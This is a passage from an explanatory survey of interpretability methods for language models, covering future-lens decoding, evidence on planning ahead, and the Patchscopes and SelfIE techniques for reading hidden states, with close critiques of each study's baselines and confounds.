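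Even the linear maps may not read "York" directly. If a state strongly predicts "New", a map can learn which token usually follows "New", even if the state contains no information about "York". This should work about as well as the bigram model. The better map beats that model by nine points on the second token, so the state probably contains some further information, though not much that one linear step can extract. The map to the vocabulary is a poor measure of what the state contains. It gets only 85.7 percent on the *next* token, which the model's own unembedding reads from the last layer without error, so 100,000 examples were evidently too few to fit the map's 206 million weights.

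The peak in the middle layers is also weaker evidence than it looks. The patched state can affect "York" only if the later position attends to it, which can happen only in the layers above the patch. A state patched in after the last layer can change the prediction at its own position but nothing beyond it. Accuracy on the second token would therefore be low for late layers even if their states fully encoded that token. The visualization fits this account, since the last-layer state at "from" gives "Back" and then "future", so the first word is right but the continuation is wrong. Accuracy may be highest in the middle layers because those states already hold the relevant information and still have enough layers above them to pass it on.

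The choice of test positions also inflates the scores. Pal and colleagues sampled only positions where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. These positions are more predictable than average, and accuracy rises with the model's confidence, so the soft prompt would probably score below 48 percent on unselected text. They selected training positions the same way, so the soft prompt could adapt to predictable text, while the bigram counts come from whole documents.

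A trained prompt can also contribute knowledge. Its ten vectors, or about 41,000 numbers, have little room to memorize facts, so the greater risk is that the prompt causes the model to compute the decoded token after the patch, when the hidden state did not already encode it. A patch at layer 14 leaves 14 layers of GPT-J, and a prompt trained to produce "York" may lead those layers to look up the location of Madison Square Garden from a state that represents only the arena. The tuned lens has a similar weakness, but its translator has only one affine map for the lookup, compared with half a language model for the soft prompt.

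Pal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model, mostly on English text, and no further than four tokens ahead. Their experiment supports the claim that middle-layer states in GPT-J carry information about the second token that the next token alone does not provide. The results for the third and fourth tokens do not show how far ahead this information reaches.

### Decodable tokens and planning

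A hidden state can help predict "York" even if the model computed nothing specifically for that token. To output "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model has to work out that the arena is in New York, and the same information makes "York" predictable as a by-product. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call such by-products breadcrumbs and contrast them with pre-caching, in which the model computes something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict a later one.

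Ordinary training rewards both. A model uses the same parameters at every position, but one can treat the parameters at position $i$ as a separate copy $\theta_i$ and ask which losses change them. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction loss at position $j$, the training gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i}\;\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve later predictions, and only these terms can train a model to pre-cache. Wu and colleagues trained models without them, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training never shapes those states for later use. If it predicts as well as an ordinary model, the breadcrumbs explanation is sufficient.

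The first experiment used a task in which breadcrumbs are not enough. The input is a series of random numbers, and the correct output at each position is usually the current number. Occasionally it is the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten numbers. A small two-layer transformer can do this only if it computes each sine as the number arrives and stores it. Ordinary training produced models that did so, and linear probes found the sines in their hidden states. The models stored the sines even when the sum was the correct output only one percent of the time, so that a stored value had about a 90 percent chance of never being needed. Myopic models did little better than a model that always outputs zero, and in one setting no better.

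On natural language the difference was small. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on web text in four ways:

| Training | What later positions can use | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Earlier states, shaped in part for later use | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Earlier states, shaped only for their own next token | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Earlier states of the ordinary model, held fixed | 3.26 |
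| Current token only | Nothing from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps 94 percent of that benefit. The locally myopic model can use each position entirely for predicting the next token, because another model supplies the earlier states, but this lowers the loss by only 0.02 compared with ordinary training. In a model of this size, most of what earlier states contribute to later predictions is therefore breadcrumbs.

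The same comparison on Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters showed that pre-caching becomes more important with size. The researchers continued training these models from existing checkpoints, which had already learned with the full gradient, so the two experiments measure the gap in different ways. GPT-J-6B is larger than any model they tested. The results don't establish how much of what the future lens decodes from GPT-J-6B is pre-caching, but they make breadcrumbs a serious explanation.

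Pre-caching alone is still less than what most people mean by planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, require that a model represent a later token in advance and that this representation shape the words leading up to it. They look for it with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal vectors into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it passes two tests:

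1. The later token is among the top tokens when the unembedding decodes the feature's direction.
2. Subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one word on the way to the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

Nainani and colleagues first tested a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Anthropic researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" and "habit" before it starts the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line's ending changed from "a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The much smaller Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no feature in it that passed both tests. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model had not chosen the rhyme in advance.

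On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned. One task required sorting pairs by their second element, so the model had to write a sorting call that ends in an index of 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma after the list's name. When the feature was suppressed, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, left out the sorting rule and failed the task. The model alternated between planning and improvising across similar tasks and even between successive tokens.

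The first test uses the logit lens, which can miss a word that early layers store in other coordinates, so Gemma may have had an undetected plan for "habit". In the second test, general damage can look like a plan. Nainani and colleagues exclude nonsensical outputs, but their definition does not require that the later token stay the same after an equally strong change to an unrelated feature.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, object to trained decoders such as those of the future lens because the decoder may add predictive power that the hidden state lacks. They instead compress groups of hidden states into a small set of discrete codes and count how often the codes for earlier and later computations occur together. The more one code reduces the uncertainty about another, the more information they share. By this measure, the states carry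 information well beyond the next token when the task requires it, but the information is concentrated near the next token when only local syntax matters. The method trains a network to compress the states, but not to predict the future. However, it measures association, and breadcrumbs also create an association between earlier and later states.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a natural test because it depends on a word the model has not yet written. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used a future-lens map to study this choice in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of one to three billion parameters.

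The researchers first trained a linear classifier on token embeddings to separate words that follow "an" from words that follow "a", using only words whose spelling agrees with their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". On words where the two disagree, such as "hour" and "university", it classified all 41 correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. After they removed the classifier's direction from the embeddings, neither a new linear classifier nor a small neural network could recover the distinction. To test whether the models use this direction, they invented 500 nouns, whose articles the models could not have memorized. They made the nouns by sampling random embeddings and varied only the component along this direction. When the models translated a Chinese sentence containing an invented noun, their choice between "a" and "an" followed that component.

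Kim and Lee then used the future-lens map to test whether the model anticipates the noun. The map takes the hidden state just before the article and predicts the distribution that the model outputs one position later, after the article. Unlike the patched runs of Pal and colleagues, the map does not receive the intervening token. Kim and Lee trained it on 90,000 examples from Wikipedia and counted a prediction as correct if the word after the article, whether or not it was a noun, was among the map's top five tokens. In late layers, its success rate was at most about 90 percent.

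That figure would mean little on its own, because they kept only examples in which the model's top predictions matched both the article and the word after it. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map at random positions, using the same filter. The table shows the best scores from their replications on larger models and in other languages. The last column shows how often intervening on the forecast reversed the model's choice of article.

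| Model | Word after the article in top five | Random-position control | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 81.8% | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Lucie 7B, French | 94.8% | 57.0% | 74.9% |
| Minerva 7B, Italian | 91.4% | 36.9% | 66.3% |

The large gap to the control doesn't have to mean that models make a special forecast before articles, because the map would do better there anyway. An article adds very little information about its noun, so almost everything that makes the noun predictable is available before the article. At a random position, the skipped token often matters a great deal, as "New" does for "York".

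The intervention was meant to show that the model uses the forecast. Kim and Lee restricted the map's matrix $W_\ell$ to rotations and reflections, so that its transpose reverses it. This let them carry the sound direction $d$ back to the position before the article:

$$s_\ell = \frac{W_\ell^\top d}{\lVert W_\ell^\top d\rVert}$$

They then set the hidden state's component along $s_\ell$ to the average for the other article. In the three small models, this reversed 84 to 90 percent of the choices at the best layer.

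There is a simpler explanation for these reversals. In the last layers, the state before the article already encodes the choice between "a" and "an", because the model is about to output the article. That choice also predicts the first sound of the noun almost perfectly, so training may have built the map partly on it. Carrying $d$ back would then give a direction that separates the two articles in the output, and pushing the state along it would change the article without involving the noun. As this explanation predicts, Kim and Lee report that the intervention has an effect only in the last layers, and that this effect appears later than the forecast. Comparing $s_\ell$ with the difference between the unembedding vectors of "an" and "a" would show how far the two directions overlap. Kim and Lee caution that an auxiliary map gives only a limited account of the model's computation.

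*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studied the same choice using features for the planned noun in Qwen-3 models. Amplifying these features improved the model's prediction of the correct next token, while amplifying random features did not. But when the researchers steered the model with the features, it often produced the planned noun and seldom "a" or "an". They also describe the planning circuits in the 4B and 8B models as nascent compared with those in the 14B model, which seems at odds with the strong effects Kim and Lee found in models of one to three billion parameters. Overall, there is good evidence that models anticipate the noun, but mixed evidence that this forecast determines the article.

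### From tokens to events

In long texts, what will happen may matter more than the exact words. For *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another model marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these labels for later events from the hidden state at the end of an earlier one.

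The probes did better than chance for at least four events ahead in every model. The researchers also trained predictors on embeddings of the text up to the same point, and the probes beat these only for the next event. Predictions further ahead may therefore reflect what any careful reader could infer from the story so far. A hidden state is computed from the text and cannot contain more information than the text, so the advantage for the next event means only that the information is easier to extract from the state.

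Jung and colleagues then steered two of the models along the probe's direction for changes in relationships. In OLMo, strong steering raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, but made the stories somewhat worse. The same procedure gave no comparable control over Gemma, whose hidden states had produced the highest probe scores of the four models.

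## Patchscopes: moving a hidden state into another prompt

*Future Lens* included runs that patched a hidden state into an unrelated prompt, where the model's own later layers decoded it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalized this method by letting the researcher choose the second prompt to suit the question. The prompt can make the model repeat a word, name a country's capital or describe a person. The answer can be a full sentence, whereas a lens gives only a ranked list of single tokens.

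### The procedure

The source prompt is the text whose hidden state the researcher wants to inspect, and the target prompt is the text that receives it. One token of the target prompt, often "x" or "?", serves as a placeholder. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ at position $i$ after layer $\ell$.
2. If necessary, transform this vector with a function $f$.
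3. Run a model on the target prompt up to layer $\ell^*$.
4. Overwrite the placeholder's hidden state at that layer with the transformed vector.
5. Run the remaining layers and read the output, or let the model continue writing.

In symbols, the fourth step is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

where $i^*$ is the position of the placeholder and the bar marks hidden states of the target run.

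Overwriting the placeholder "x" at layer $\ell^*$ leaves its hidden states below that layer in place, so patching at a later layer leaves more of them. If the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, these states don't affect the first output token, which is computed from the overwritten state. But when the model generates further tokens, their positions can attend to the leftover states, and the text may drift towards describing the letter "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination.

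### Five choices

The source prompt, position, model and layer determine which hidden state is under inspection. A patchscope is then a set of five choices about how to read it:

- **The target prompt** determines what the model does with the vector, such as repeating it or completing a sentence about it.
- **The target position** is the place of the placeholder in that prompt.
- **The mapping** $f$ is usually the identity, which leaves the vector as it is, but it can also be a trained linear or affine map.
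- **The target model** can be the source model or a different one.
- **The target layer** is the layer at which the vector enters the target run.

Some later work varies the mapping by scaling up the vector. *Superscopes* (2025) amplifies internal representations before the model interprets them. In *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024), Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues replaced a hidden state with the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature, multiplied by a scale factor, and had the model explain the feature.

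The earlier lenses correspond to particular choices:

| Method | Target prompt | Target position | Mapping | Target model | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No effect | Any | Identity | Same | Last |
| Tuned lens | No effect | Any | Trained affine map | Same | Last |
| Future lens, linear map to a final-layer state | No effect | Any | Linear map trained on a later position | Same | Last |
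| Future lens, patched run | Generic or soft prompt | Last prompt token | Identity | Same | Same as source |

After a patch at the last layer, only the normalization and the unembedding remain. Neither uses information from other positions, so the rest of the target prompt makes no difference. Ghandeharioun and colleagues list the future lens as a single method with a linear mapping and a fixed or learned prompt. This merges two decoders that Pal and colleagues kept separate, since they applied the linear maps without a prompt and patched hidden states into prompts without mapping them first.

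The same scheme covers experiments that are not meant to produce readable words, such as attention knockout, where the mapping replaces the vector with zeros. Ghandeharioun and colleagues value the notation because it connects methods that seemed unrelated and makes untried combinations easy to see. They do not claim it as a contribution, and a scheme this broad explains little by itself.

Little theory guides these choices. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, an interactive article for general readers, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with the same layer for source and target. For open-ended descriptions they suggest an earlier target layer, and they put the placeholder late in the prompt to limit contamination. They say they do not yet have general design guidelines and that complex questions may require testing many configurations.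 A researcher who tests many configurations can eventually find one that gives the expected answer, so a reading should be tested on examples that were not used to choose the configuration.

### What the cut removes and what the later layers add

The difference between a patchscope and a lens is easiest to see in the formula for the model's output. With $C$ for the hidden states at earlier positions, which the layers read through attention, the output logits are

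$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'};\,C)\Big]W_U$$

The logit lens drops the sum, and the tuned lens replaces it with an affine function of $h_\ell$. A patchscope that inserts $h_\ell$ unchanged at the same layer and in the last position keeps the sum but takes $C$ from the target prompt instead of the source prompt.

This matters because the later layers of the original run can still copy information from the source text. In the 2020 "plasma" test, the model's late layers apparently copied the word from an earlier position, so its correct final answer doesn't show that a middle-layer state already held the word. The earlier "plasma" is not available in a patched run. If the model still outputs the word, the patched vector must have carried the information needed to produce it.

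After a hidden state is moved into another prompt, the later layers can still add knowledge of their own. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows that the model can decode some information from the vector with the help of its later computation, but not that the vector stores all of it. For example, if a hidden state that represents only France replaces the one at x in the target prompt "The capital of x is", the remaining layers can look up the capital and answer "Paris".

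A prompt that only requires repetition reduces this risk but does not remove it. The state may represent both France and the fact that a capital should come next. An MLP needs only that state to look up the capital, so it can do so in any prompt. The output would again be "Paris", although the state did not yet contain the word. If the model instead needs attention to read the word "capital" from the source text, it cannot complete the lookup in the new prompt, and the output is more likely to be "France".

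### The token-identity prompt

To predict the model's next token from a middle layer, Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a target prompt that demonstrates copying:

$$\text{tok}_1 \rightarrow \text{tok}_1;\ \ \text{tok}_2 \rightarrow \text{tok}_2;\ \ \dots;\ \ ?$$

Both the tokens and their number, between one and ten, are random. The source hidden state replaces the hidden state of the final "?" at the layer it came from, without any mapping. The decoded distribution is the model's output at that position.

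In the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", the hidden state at "in" mostly represents that word in the first layers and increasingly represents the next token, "New", in later ones. A patchscope prompt that favours copying should make the model output whichever token the state represents at that depth. We should therefore expect low agreement with the model's next token in the earliest layers, even if the patchscope works perfectly.

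Using the same layer for source and target also avoids the coordinate mismatch that makes the logit lens fail. In the earlier toy example, a later layer moved "Paris" into the coordinates that the unembedding reads. That layer still runs after the patch, and if its update does not depend on the source text, it makes the same correction as before, so no one has to train a translator.

The experiment reads a copy of the token immediately after "?", but in the prompt's examples an arrow follows the first copy of each token, so the literal continuation is another arrow. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) uses a version without arrows, in which each random token appears twice in a row, so the literal continuation is a copy.

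Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how much the demonstrations matter on LLaMA2 13B. Results were stable across five random sets of tokens, particularly in the upper layers. They also tried a target prompt with no demonstrations, only padding tokens followed by one ordinary token. The padding kept the patched state at its original position in the sequence. This prompt was less effective overall, so running the later layers without the source text does not explain the whole result. The demonstrations also contribute, even though their literal continuation is an arrow.

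### Next-token results

The main experiment used LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B. The researchers took 12,000 samples from the Pile, cut each to a random length, and set aside 2,000 for evaluation. They used precision@1 and surprisal to compare the token-identity patchscope with the logit lens and with a trained affine map that they label "Tuned Lens".

From layer 10 upwards, the patchscope did better than both alternatives on all four models. The models have 28 to 40 layers, so layer 10 is a quarter to just over a third of the way up. Ghandeharioun and colleagues report a gain of up to 98 percent in layers 18 to 22, but do not say whether it is relative or in percentage points. A relative gain is more plausible, because a gap of 98 points would require one method to be almost always right and the other almost always wrong.

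All three methods did worse in the first ten layers. The patchscope performed about as well as the logit lens, and the trained map did slightly better than both. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that training helped the map, and that these layers are still resolving the input's meaning in context.

The Patchscopes paper concludes that early hidden states usually carry the information for the prediction regardless of their context. The experiment supports this for the layers where the patchscope works, but a correct reading from layer 20 means only that the remaining layers could finish the prediction without looking at the source text again, though they may still have had much to compute. This agrees with Yom Din and colleagues' finding that linearly approximating attention did less harm than linearly approximating the other parts of GPT-2's layers.

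### The baseline was not the tuned lens of 2023

The "Tuned Lens" in this comparison differs from the method Belrose and colleagues introduced. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the least-squares regression of Yom Din and colleagues, with a constant vector added, instead of the KL loss. Regression can favour the wrong token, as the earlier example with averaged vectors showed.

The regression also had little data. It used 10,000 examples, each with one hidden state per layer. LLaMA2 13B has a width of 5,120, so the fit has to determine 5,121 numbers for each entry of the final state. Under textbook assumptions, with no penalty on large coefficients, the expected squared error of a least-squares fit on new data exceeds that of the best possible linear map by a factor of about

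$$\frac{n}{n-d}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the width. Here that is 10,000 / 4,880, or about 2. The formula that Ghandeharioun and colleagues minimized has no such penalty. In Yom Din and colleagues' work on the largest GPT-2, the factor was only 1.2. The original tuned lenses trained on more than 6,000 times as many positions as this regression.

The results therefore show that the token-identity patchscope predicts the output better than direct decoding or a regression fitted to a small sample, but not that it beats a KL-trained tuned lens. The regression was ahead in the first ten layers despite these limitations, so a properly trained lens would probably have a clearer advantage there.

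A fair comparison of predictions would still favour the patchscope in the middle layers because it applies more computation than a translator, which has little to do with how well it reads the vector. A state patched in at layer 20 of a 40-layer model passes through 20 real layers, while a translator applies one affine map. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation in their appendix. Yom Din and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect in a 24-layer GPT-2, where some schemes that alternated real layers with linear maps agreed with the model's output more often than a single map straight to the last layer.

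The Jacobian lens did worst at predicting the output, although it was the best of the three lenses at showing intermediate concepts. The next-token results therefore don't show how well a patchscope would find the intermediate concept "Mars" when the output is "red".

A token-identity patchscope needs no training data, so it can be used on a new open model immediately, but each reading takes more computation than a lens does. Decoding all the hidden states of a 20-token text in a 40-layer model takes 800 patched runs, each passing through about 20 layers on average. A lens needs at most one extra matrix multiplication per state before the unembedding.

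### Reading a small model with a larger one

The target model can be different from the source model. A larger model might be able to describe in words what a smaller one represents but cannot express. To test whether a larger model can read a smaller model's states at all, Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the next-token experiment within two model families, Vicuna and Pythia.

Patching a hidden state from one model into another requires a mapping. Vicuna 7B's hidden states have 4,096 entries and Vicuna 13B's have 5,120, so the vector would not fit. Even two models of equal width would generally store the same information in different coordinates. The researchers therefore fitted affine maps from the smaller model's layers to the larger model's. Each map for Vicuna has about 21 million weights, and covering every pair of layers would require 1,280 maps. Cross-model patching thus loses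 the method's main convenience, that it needs no training.

Precision@1 reached 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. It was highest when the source and target layers were at similar depths, and patching into an early layer of the larger model worked best. Patching between models has a precedent in model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which an affine map was enough to join the networks with little loss of performance. They describe the tuned lens as stitching a middle layer to the unembedding of the same model.

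The fitted map makes the reading harder to interpret. If it is trained on pairs of states that the two models produce on the same text, it learns to predict the larger model's state at the target layer. When the target layer is proportionally deeper in its model than the source layer is in its own, the map can predict results that the smaller model has not yet computed, as a tuned-lens translator can. This is less of a concern for layers at similar relative depths, which were also among the most accurate. The experiment shows that the larger model can decode the smaller one's predictions, but not that it can find information the smaller model could not have expressed itself.

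An affine map can also change the output without transferring any content. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports this in small monolingual models. It patched states from one model's run on a fact, such as a country's capital, into another model's run on a different fact of the same kind. With an affine map, the probability of the transferred capital changed because of a uniform shift, not because the concept had transferred. The study therefore reports results from orthogonal maps, which can only rotate or reflect a vector. A constant shift cannot explain a precision of 0.7 or 0.8 on varied text, where the correct token keeps changing, but it could easily mislead a researcher who looks at a single fact. Patching in mapped states from unrelated prompts would reveal the shift.

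Ghandeharioun and colleagues leave patching between different model families to future work. These models may differ in architecture. Hussein and colleagues point out that they also split text into tokens differently, which strongly affects what the hidden states represent.

### SelfIE

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a closely related method at the same time. The method uses a chat model's ability to summarize a message. They put a placeholder where the user's message would be, overwrite it with a hidden state, and have the model complete a reply that begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

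In patchscope terms, SelfIE uses an instruction as its target prompt, the identity as its mapping and the source model as its target model. Unlike the token-identity patchscope, it replaces five copies of the placeholder with the same vector, always at layer 3, even if the vector comes from layer 60. Patching this early leaves few contaminated layers below the patch and many above it to produce a description, but it assumes that an early layer can use a vector from a much later one. Chen and colleagues expect this to work because the residual stream should give the layers a common representation, and they rely on their experiments to confirm it.

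SelfIE also includes a check on which words of a description depend on the hidden state. A model that has written "Mount Everest" may go on to write "is a popular tourist attraction" simply because the phrase is a likely continuation. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a relevancy score for each token $t_i$ of the description:

$$P(t_i \mid I,\, t_{<i},\, h) - P(t_i \mid I,\, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the interpretation prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the description so far, and $h$ is the inserted state. The second term comes from a run with the ordinary placeholder in place of $h$. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.9 with the state and 0.2 without it, its score is 0.7. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.8 in both runs, its score is zero, so the reader can disregard it.

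The score filters out text that follows from earlier words of the description, but not facts that the model retrieves using the inserted state. If a state represents France and the prompt makes the model name a capital, "Paris" gets a high score, because the model would not have written it without that state.

To measure SelfIE's accuracy, Chen and colleagues used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat and TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each text described a series of actions and the resulting states of various objects. The researchers took the hidden state at the last mention of one object and had the model choose between two descriptions, only one of which was true. SelfIE was right in about 60 to 80 percent of cases, with higher accuracy for hidden states from later layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the lower end of this range is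 weak evidence that the description reflects the hidden state.

Inserting the hidden state before layer 20 generally worked better than inserting it later, probably because late insertion leaves too few layers to carry the information to the end of the prompt. Smaller models gave worse readings, largely because they did not follow the instruction. The 7-billion-parameter version gave something other than one of the two options in 27 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version. When the researchers excluded those answers, models of different sizes were about equally accurate. A poor description can therefore result from the model's difficulty with the prompt rather than a lack of information in the hidden state.

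Chen and colleagues also used the readings to decide where to edit a model. Their prompts told it to value humans above aliens, and it did so in all 100 test scenarios. They then adjusted layer 6 so that its output moved towards a vector that SelfIE described as an idea about equality. After this edit, the model treated humans and aliens equally in 96 scenarios, compared with one after a similar edit using random vectors. This is causal evidence that SelfIE can identify vectors that affect the model's behaviour, though a vector can have the expected effect even if its description is partly wrong.

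## Reading attributes, entities and intermediate answers with patchscopes

The token-identity prompt recovers only the model's next token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used other target prompts to try to read facts about a named subject, descriptions of an entity, and answers to two-step questions from hidden states. For the facts and two-step questions, they tried many layers per item and counted a success if any layer worked, which raises the scores by an unknown amount.

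### Attributes of a named subject

Each test item, taken from a dataset by Hernandez and colleagues, consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States", "largest city" and "New York City". The patchscopes researchers found five text snippets that mention each subject, ran GPT-J on them and saved the hidden state at the subject's last token, here "States". They then patched this state over "x" in a target prompt that expresses the relation, such as "The largest city in x", and had the model generate 20 tokens. They kept only items for which GPT-J produces the object when it reads the subject's written name, so the experiment tests whether the hidden state can replace the name.

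For comparison, they trained a logistic regression probe at each layer, which picks the object from those in its training data. Twelve tasks, with 1,453 data points in total, had enough data for the probe. The table gives the accuracy of both methods, averaged over the layers the hidden state was taken from.

| Task | Probe | Patchscope | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% | Patchscope |
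| Food's country | 5.1% | 63.8% | Patchscope |
| Task done by tool | 10.1% | 48.1% | Patchscope |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% | Patchscope |
| Fruit's outside colour | 35.5% | 71.0% | Patchscope |
| Substance's phase | 73.8% | 91.9% | Patchscope |
| Object's category | 65.6% | 54.8% | Probe |
| Fruit's inside colour | 37.4% | 38.0% | Neither |
| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% | Neither |
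| Company of a product | 58.9% | 63.2% | Neither |
| Athlete's position | 75.9% | 72.2% | Neither |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8% | 46.3% | Neither |

The largest gaps reflect the probe's training data at least as much as the hidden states. A probe can predict only objects it saw in training, and most companies have a CEO that no other company has, so it usually cannot identify the CEO of a company missing from its training data. On the two tasks about athletes, where many subjects share an answer, the probe did about as well as the patchscope. Six of the twelve tasks also had fewer than 40 data points, which the researchers split three ways for training and testing. They left seven more tasks out of the main comparison because the probe scored zero on them. One of these was identifying a country's largest city, the paper's own example, on which the patchscope reached 67.8 percent. The results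 still show a practical advantage of patchscopes, which need no list of possible answers.

The scoring rule also favoured the patchscope. For each source layer, the researchers patched the state into each of GPT-J's 28 layers and counted the item as correct if the object appeared anywhere in any of the 28 continuations. The probe had only one guess. This probably matters little for a CEO's name, because a model is unlikely to write the right name by accident. It matters more when there are few possible answers. A substance is usually a solid, a liquid or a gas, and 28 continuations of 20 tokens could easily include the right word whatever vector the researchers patched in. The patchscope's accuracy on this task had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points across source layers, compared with 5 to 19 points on the other eleven tasks, as one would expect if the hidden state contributed little.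 Patching in states from unrelated subjects would settle whether it did.

The significance tests compare the two methods' accuracies across layers, treating each layer as a separate observation. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the tests overstate the amount of independent evidence. They also do not show that the difference would hold for new subjects.

Accuracy depended strongly on the source layer. The patchscope beat the probe consistently in early layers and did as well or better in the middle ones. Almost all the cases where it did worse were in late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute the decline to the training objective. By the late layers, the state at "States" has to predict the next word of the snippet, perhaps "of" or "has", and represents the country less directly. Hernandez and colleagues had found a related pattern with linear maps from subject to object,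 whose accuracy fell in late layers unless the object was the next token.

When a probe can read an attribute from a late layer but the patchscope cannot, the state must still contain the attribute in a form that the model's own layers no longer pick up easily. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that a trained mapping between the source and target layers might recover it, but they did not test this.

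### Entities, layer by layer

The second experiment examines how a model's representation of a name develops over the first ten layers. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", only the last token can attend to the whole name. Its hidden state at first represents little more than "Wales", and attention then adds information from the earlier tokens.

The target prompt lists three names with short descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends in "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the hidden state from the end of the name they wanted to examine, put it in place of the state of "x" at the same layer, and let the model write a description. The table gives paraphrases of what Vicuna 13B wrote for two names.

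| Layer | "Diana, Princess of Wales" | "Paris Hilton" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A country in the United Kingdom | A type of pasta |
| 2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Hilton Hotels |
| 3 | A country in Europe | A hotel chain |
| 4 | A title of female sovereigns and queens consort | A hotel company |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | A socialite |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles | A socialite |
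| 7 | Not shown | A placeholder for a variable |

The Diana readings show that the hidden state incorporates more distant words at higher layers. The target prompt doesn't contain the rest of the name, so by layer 6 the patched vector must contain enough information to identify her. No earlier lens gives this kind of reading. The logit lens is least reliable in these layers, and a probe would need a class for every entity that might appear at an intermediate layer, including wrong ones. For "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B described Great Britain at layer 1, then the Wall Street crash of 1929, and first described Alexander at layer 5. The intermediate descriptions also depend on the model. For "Will Smith", Vicuna first described the Smithsonian, while Pythia first described the gun maker Smith & Wesson.

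Some of these interpretations rest on the researchers' judgement. They interpreted the pasta in the Paris Hilton example as rigatoni because the last token of "Hilton" is "ton" and the model continued it with "y". In the first few layers, the model often seems to complete a word fragment, and such completions reflect common words more than what the hidden state holds.

To measure the trend, they compared the descriptions generated for the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a question-answering dataset, with those on Wikipedia. Their main measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on the length of the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones.

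### Why late patching spoils a description

The fall after layer 5 does not necessarily mean that the state loses the entity. From layer 7 on, Vicuna described "Paris Hilton" as a variable or a placeholder, which fits the letter "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to placeholder contamination, the influence of the states computed for "x" in the layers below the patch.

With a patch after layer 7, for example, later positions still attend to the letter's states in layers 1 to 7 and to the person's states only from layer 8 up. According to the Diana readings, a model resolves what a name refers to in these early layers, so the letter's leftover states do the most damage there.

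A James Bond example supports this account. At layer 9, the model still described the subject of the 007 films. At layer 10, it described a variable that stands for the number of a film in the James Bond series. The vector evidently still encodes Bond, but the description combines him with the placeholder.

Because the source and target layers were always the same, the experiment cannot separate a change in the state from a change in the contamination. Varying the source layer while keeping the target layer fixed early in the model would separate them. SelfIE already does this, always inserting the vector at layer 3. Ghandeharioun and colleagues propose trying other placeholders and patching several tokens or layers at once. Contamination also affects the attribute experiment, since the answer could appear anywhere in 20 tokens. Accuracy in that experiment was lower for late target layers.

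In another experiment, Vicuna 13B described hidden states from Vicuna 7B. Its descriptions of both popular and rare entities were generally closer to Wikipedia's than those Vicuna 7B wrote from its own states. In the Pythia family, however, the 6.9-billion-parameter model did better than the 12-billion one at describing its own states, and using the larger model helped less, so a larger explaining model is not always better. A higher score could also come from information the larger model already has about the entity, which word overlap can't distinguish from a better reading of the hidden state.

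### Two-step questions

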